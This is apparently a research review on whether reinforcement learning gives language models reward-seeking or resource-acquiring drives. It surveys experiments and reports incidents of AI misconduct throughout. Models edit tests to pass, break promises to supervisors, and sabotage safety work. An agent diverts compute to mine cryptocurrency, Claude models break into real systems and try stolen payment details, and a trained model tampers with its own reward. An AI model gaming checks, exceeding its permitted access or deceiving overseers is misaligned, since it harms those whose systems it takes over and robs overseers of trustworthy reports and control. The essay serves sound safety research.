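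Reward-seekers could also aim at different points in the process that selects them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes, among others, an AI that cares only about the reward that follows from its current action and one that wants influence after deployment, even if it has to give up reward to get it. Developers could tell some of these apart by credibly offering a high reward for doing something useless. An AI that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to be deployed should refuse because accepting would give developers a reason to retrain it.

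Training doesn't necessarily produce the motive that fits it perfectly. Many models probably finish training without discovering hacks that would have raised their scores, and what they learned from human text still strongly affects their behaviour. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to store than many narrow ones, but narrow ones are quicker to act on. Mallen and Shlegeris think a mixture of motives is least likely when training is very varied, because narrow motives give an AI little guidance on a new kind of task. Developers also test their models and change the training when they dislike what they see, which makes open reward-seekers less likely but may miss a careful schemer.

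In a 2026 clarification, Mallen stressed that the model leaves out a lot, most importantly what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. Such reflection might be the main influence on those motives. If training left an AI with a liking for bigger budgets in some situations, the AI might decide that the liking was pointless, or it might conclude that it values resources in general and start gathering them where it never had before. Mallen also expects AI motives to keep changing after deployment once AIs have better memory and can pass ideas to one another, somewhat as human culture changes what people want.

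### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and an AI that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so researchers need a way to tell the two apart. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing what models believed about the grader. Their method is similar to a devaluation test, but it changes the agent's beliefs about which behaviour is rewarded and leaves the actual reward unchanged.

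The team trained copies of each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. The documents described what the grader and other people preferred, but never how AI models behaved, so that the models could not simply copy that behaviour. Telling a model in its instructions what the grader wanted would have been simpler, but a capable model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done whatever it thought would impress the testers.

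In early trials, the team changed beliefs about one party at a time, and this didn't work. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, decided that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The final version therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy writes in style A, then

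gap = R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither made the code better.

To check the method, the team trained each model to please a known party, then tested whether the gap identified that party. The gap nearly always did so for models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because it had learned its role less well.

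The team then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to everything they read. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

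The effect was also large when the choice was more serious. To finish a programming task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, and then use it. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9 per cent if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents, so the main effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

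Training a model to hack also made it follow the grader more. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

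These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader wants. They count against the view that training only strengthens habits of doing the task. They don't refute Turner's stricter claim, because following a grader's preference about quotation marks is different from tampering with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also say that they can't tell from their method whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

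A version of the experiment could test for an acquisitive drive. One copy of a model would learn that the grader marks down unused machines while users like spare capacity, and the other copy would learn the reverse. A reward-seeker should request however many machines the grader rewards, while an AI that wanted machines for their own sake should request plenty in both cases.

### What each explanation predicts

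The table gives the four explanations' predictions for an AI with fixed weights. The surplus is the amount of a resource beyond what the AI can use for the task or anything later. The AI knows it can't use the surplus, and it knows about any penalty.

| Explanation | Surplus is free | Surplus lowers the score | New task, no scoring in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitive drive | Gathers it | Gathers some of it if the drive outweighs the penalty | Gathers, even beyond what is useful |
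| Task-specific rules | Gathers it if familiar cues are present | Often still gathers it if the cues are present | Gathers only if the task resembles old ones |
| Planning towards another goal | Has no reason to gather it | Leaves it | Gathers what its goal requires |
| Reward-seeking | Has no reason to gather it, unless it thinks the grader likes large reserves | Leaves it | Unclear, because it depends on whether the AI suspects hidden scoring |

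The last entry is uncertain because a reward-seeker has nothing definite to aim at when nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues think its behaviour would then not be tied to what developers want. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably act as if it might still be in training, in which case it would gather whatever it thought a grader would reward.

It is hard to tell a planner from a reward-seeker by offering surplus resources. Either would leave a surplus if taking it lowered its score, and neither has a reason to take one that doesn't affect its score, though either might do so out of habit. Changing the AI's beliefs about the grader would separate them better, unless the planner wants the grader's approval as a means, as a schemer does.

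An AI with an acquisitive drive and an AI with a set of task-specific rules should both take a surplus that carries no penalty on familiar tasks. On a new task without the old cues, only the one with the drive should gather more than it can use. Adding a penalty is a less helpful way to tell them apart, because an AI with a weak drive will give up the surplus to save its score, just as a planner or a reward-seeker would.

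## What do language models trained by reinforcement do with resources they do not need?

Researchers can easily offer an agent in a maze something it has no use for, such as a spare key once every chest is open. This is harder with a language model, because extra money, access or computing power could always be useful later. Most tests of language models therefore measure whether a model takes more than its task requires, which a cautious planner might also do.

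### Extra access on a server

System administrators can often give themselves more access than a job needs, so their work is a natural setting for testing whether models do the same. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven language models in charge of a sandbox, a computer sealed off from the outside world. Each model did ten tasks in a row within one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. It could see the names of the tasks still to come and received feedback from automatic tests on how well it was doing. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks where the model could succeed without extra access, though having it would be an advantage. One task was to create an account for an auditor who only needed to read the system's logs. A model could do only that, or it could also give itself unrestricted control of the machine.

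The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. Each worked under four sets of instructions. One set was plain, one threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests, one warned that people would review its work for shortcuts, and one did both. Ten runs of each combination made 2,800 tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the seven, then judged all the records. It flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.82 per cent. Two human annotators reviewed the 51 and upheld 40. They also looked at 51 tasks that the judge had passed as innocent, chosen at random, and agreed with it every time. Azarm and colleagues used these checks to correct the rate:

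corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the judge flags, and specificity is the share of innocent tasks it does not flag. Azarm and colleagues put sensitivity at 1 and specificity at 2,749/2,760, or about 0.996. The corrected rate is 0.0142/0.996, or 1.43 per cent, the same as dividing the 40 confirmed cases by 2,800.

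The sensitivity of 1 is the weak point because it assumes that the judge missed no real cases among the 2,749 tasks it didn't flag. If 5.7 per cent of those tasks were real cases, the judge would have missed more than 150, but a random sample of 51 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The annotators went on to check more tasks, though not all of them, and still found none, so the true number is probably much lower.

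Resource acquisition, which covered hoarding, exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data, averaged 0.87 per cent before correction. The average is of scores between 0 and 1, so it isn't exactly a share of tasks. More than half of it came from GPT-5 mini, whose overall rate of power-seeking after correction was only 0.28 per cent. Azarm and colleagues didn't correct the figures for individual categories, and the judge tended to flag too much, so 0.87 per cent is probably too high.

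Counting such cases without reading the records is risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.56 per cent, but much of this seems to have been confusion. After finishing a task, it would see the name of the next one in the queue and start work before being told what the task was. In one run it made up a data-processing job and installed two programs for it, mistakenly treating them as needed. When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to tasks it had failed earlier, saying that it was doing so to raise its pass rate above 70 per cent. This was a useful step towards staying in service, but it did not involve gaining any access.

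The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 14 tasks under the plain instructions and 7 under the threat alone, too few for the difference to mean much. Difficulty seemed to matter more, since the rate of power-seeking was 8.7 per cent on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 per cent on those that took five or fewer. A model that plans might seek extra access when it gets stuck, but a confused model might also do so and take more turns. The pattern was clear within GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and absent in four of the other models.

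The SysAdmin test can't show whether a model wanted access for its own sake or for its task, because the extra access was always potentially useful. The low rates are still evidence against a strong drive to acquire resources in these models, since they left plenty of access untaken. They are weaker evidence against a mild drive that instructions can restrain. Azarm and colleagues had also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator rights where using them was standard practice, and all seven models are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the team explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, so it does at least catch blatant cases.

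A small change would make the test more informative. The researchers could tell the model that this is its last task and that they will wipe the machine as soon as it finishes, but leave extra access available after the work is done. A model that understood this and still took the extra access would have no obvious further use for it.

### Scenarios that invite a useful step

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tested whether language models trained by reinforcement are more likely than other models to pursue instrumental goals. This is close to this section's question, but a model can score highly on such a test just by being good at working out what would help it.

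InstrumentalEval, the benchmark from that work, has 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring and self-replication. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave the benchmark to three versions of the open model Qwen3, at two sizes. The Base version had only been through pretraining, the Instruct version had learned to follow instructions, and the Thinking version had further training for long chains of reasoning. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with a short instruction either to put finishing the objective first and keep control of the resources needed for it, or to be transparent and accept being overridden. The table gives the percentage of usable replies that proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour.

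| Qwen3 version | Told to protect its ability to act | Told to accept oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9 | 23.5 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8 | 4.2 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| 30B Base | 60.0 | 25.4 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2 | 4.2 |

The wording of the prompt made far more difference than the kind of training. Under encouragement, the Thinking version scored higher than the Instruct version at the smaller size and lower at the larger one. Under discouragement, the Thinking version scored slightly higher at both sizes, but the gap at 30B was about one reply. The versions differ in more than reinforcement, so even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret. Every prompt either encouraged or discouraged the model, so the figures don't show what it would do without either.

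The Base models had received no rewards, yet when encouraged they wrote instrumental plans in at least 60 per cent of their usable replies.

Tests in a simulated economy can come closer to separating greed from need. *Human Values Matter* (2026) studies communities of language-model agents that work in factories and can starve, and classifies their actions by apparent purpose. An agent that attacks another to get the little it needs to survive counts as preserving itself, while one that attacks when it is already secure counts as seeking power. This distinction is sensible, but an agent with no love of wealth might still build up more than it needs in the short term, because the reserve could save it from starving next month.

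*Alignment Tampering* (2026), a paper on how training on human feedback can strengthen a model's biases, uses "resource acquisition" to describe a model asking the user for more information, data or resources so that it can help better. A reader who saw only the label might mistake this for something more sinister, such as hoarding.

### Does training on a few tasks change a model's character?

Turner's argument for an acquisitive drive depends on whether rewards for particular actions can change how a model behaves in very different situations. Researchers have studied this mostly by rewarding models for cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on tasks where the cheats worked. Around when it learned to cheat,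 the model also began trying to sabotage safety work, though nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

The result is hard to reproduce reliably. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Many of the models learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour varied a lot between models and between tests. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8 per cent of the time on average across six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time in one of them. It averaged about 2 per cent on the other five.

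Cheating spread even less in an experiment without the documents. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 discover cheats for themselves on a varied set of coding tasks. Both models then cheated more on new tasks too. But on the six tests from the Anthropic study, both scored close to zero before and after training, apart from some misbehaviour that Kimi K2.5 already showed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them, because cheating rose mainly on tasks like those in training. A general drive for reward should have raised it fairly evenly wherever there was a score to gain. They add that longer or more varied training might have had a broader effect.

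One of Yudelson and Ivanov's tests checked whether a model that had to speed up some calculations would take more processors than it was entitled to. The model cheated more on this test as training on the other tasks went on, but mostly by doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the answers, which raised its score without extra processors. An AI with a drive to gather resources should have favored taking the processors, so this looks more like a model trying to get a good score, or applying a familiar kind of trick. This is a single test, and training had not rewarded the model for gathering processors.

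*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that found much worse behaviour but a similar limit. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside organisations to steal the answers to a test, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The original model never carried out an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader or no high reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task.

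This is close to what the reward-seeking explanation predicts. The model would take access that didn't belong to it in order to score well. A drive to acquire things should also have appeared when there was no grader, although ordinary tests for misalignment might not give a model much to acquire.

Good behaviour seems to spread more widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models in the usual way but replaced 5 per cent of the training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A model whose replacement conversations were all about health did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. On a test with impossible coding problems, it scored 40 per cent for not cheating, compared with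 13.6 per cent for the other model.

The team then used conversations covering many subjects and rewarded the model for being generally helpful, rather than for the beneficial traits. This produced no significant improvement, whereas rewarding the traits in the same conversations improved results on 7 of 10 tests. So the improvement came from what the team rewarded. The model trained on the traits also refused more requests, 2.7 per cent in everyday chats compared with 1.5. The extra refusals don't explain the improvement, because the model still did better when the team counted only questions that both models had answered.

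These results count against the idea that reinforcement can only teach narrow rules, but they don't establish that rewarding resource gathering would produce a broad drive. Neither MacDiarmid's team nor Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded models for gathering resources as such, and the beneficial traits included resisting the temptation to seek power.

Honesty may also be a special case. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and entrenches some of them. A character who is honest as a doctor would probably be honest as an accountant too, so rewarding honesty about medicines can strengthen a character who is honest about everything. Gathering supplies is less revealing of character, because both a conscientious quartermaster and a robber baron do it. Rewarding a model for requesting forty machines could strengthen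 either character, though the quartermaster would return any machines he couldn't use.

A finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports this. When their training prompts made cheating acceptable, models still learned to cheat but developed less of the broader misbehaviour, presumably because cheating with permission suggests a less dishonest character. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for requesting budget through the proper channels should be less likely to become greedy in general than one rewarded for taking budget it has been refused. Nobody yet knows how large this difference would be.

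### Models that took what nobody had offered

An AI agent began mining cryptocurrency on its developers' computers, which may be the closest thing to spontaneous hoarding on record. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how it happened while a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was building an agent called ROME. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, and the developers first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting. But the alerts kept returning, and their times matched episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. Among other things, the agent had diverted processors from training to mining. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks didn't require it.

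The developers of an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency called such events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but did not explain what the mining was instrumental to. Headlines such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) go further and suggest that the agent had plans of its own. The agent might have expected money to help with its task, or wanted money for its own sake. It might also have been copying a pattern from its training text, since people have written a great deal about hijacked servers, which are often used to mine cryptocurrency. To find out, the team could have rerun the episodes after telling the agent that money would be of no use, and given the same tasks to the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

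It is also unclear which model took the computing power. The developers describe the events as happening during reinforcement learning, but in a passage about collecting examples for ROME to learn from, and they ran several language models to collect such examples. The incident is good evidence that language-model agents sometimes take computing power they do not need, but poor evidence that reinforcement gave one of them a desire for it.

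Better documented incidents suggest a narrower motive. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept pursuing the exercise even when this could do harm, and that they reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems they attacked were real. It found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task".

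One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, sought money to pay for something that would help it progress in the exercise. It tried to use other people's payment details and to find cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free alternative and carried on. A model that wanted money for its own sake would have had a reason to keep looking for it. Claude Mythos 5 might have stopped only because it had failed, but the episode fits an instrumental desire better than a terminal one.

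Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, and found no other incidents as serious. This result is reassuring about break-ins, but it is much weaker evidence about hoarding, because the search began by looking for signs of internet access. A model could have collected spare machines inside its sandbox without leaving any such signs.

An AI without a drive to acquire things can still do a lot of damage with other people's property. In simulated versions of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But if Anthropic's diagnosis is right, such a model should have no further use for whatever it has taken once the task is over.

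### What the models had already read

Every model in these studies was trained on text about human ambition and fictional machines that seize power before reinforcement learning began. If a finished model collects processors it does not need, reinforcement may have created that tendency, strengthened it, or left it unchanged. Testing only the finished model can't distinguish these possibilities.

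Training a model on text can change how it behaves, even without rewards. Before any reinforcement, Golechha and colleagues trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing ways to cheat. This significantly raised the rate of broader misbehaviour in two of the four, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such rise in their model. Stories about hoarding could presumably have a similar effect.

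Reading also affects what reinforcement can teach a model later, because a reward can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a copy of the model Qwen2-7B that had first been given supervised training began to improve immediately, while the plain version needed about 40 training steps before its reward rose sharply. A smaller model, which at first gave the desired answer only 0.3 per cent of the time, mostly failed to learn it.

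Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement mainly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do or can also teach it something new. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, when rewards depend only on the final answer, a model may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on where it started. But a model can easily stumble on many forms of resource gathering, such as asking for a second machine, without having read about people who amassed wealth. Pretraining probably matters more for how the model interprets such a request, and so for whether the habit grows into something like ambition.

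Comparing a model before and after reinforcement would help to separate the sources, provided there was a suitable control. Researchers could start with a model that follows instructions but has had little reinforcement, since base models sometimes reply with gibberish. They would first measure how often the model takes machines it knows are useless, then train two copies on the same tasks for the same length of time. Gathering extra machines would raise the first copy's score. The second copy would start each task with all the machines it could use, so gathering more would not raise its score.

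Suppose the starting model takes useless machines in 10 per cent of tests, the second copy in 15 per cent and the first copy in 40 per cent. Earlier training would then account for 10 percentage points, reinforcement in general for another 5, and the reward for gathering machines for the remaining 25. Those 25 points might still depend on what the model had read. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with a model whose pretraining text contained far fewer stories about greed, though this would be expensive.

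Researchers have carried out parts of this design. Qi and colleagues compared their model with the version they had started from, as did Yudelson and Ivanov, and Højmark and colleagues tested o3 at several points in its training. Golechha and colleagues had the best control, a copy of each model that went through the same reinforcement with the cheats disabled. In one case the control also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so comparing the model only before and after training would have overstated the effect of cheating. Anthropic searched its own training runs for the biased reasoning behind the cybersecurity incidents and found examples, but no increase as training went on.

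These comparisons concern cheating, pleasing a grader or reasoning badly. None of them rewarded models for gathering resources as such and then offered them a surplus they knew was useless. A business or trading game would suit this test, as long as the model earned its reward for something other than money, such as delivering medicines on time. Researchers could tell the model after its last delivery that the game was over and its balance would be wiped, then see whether it made another trade.
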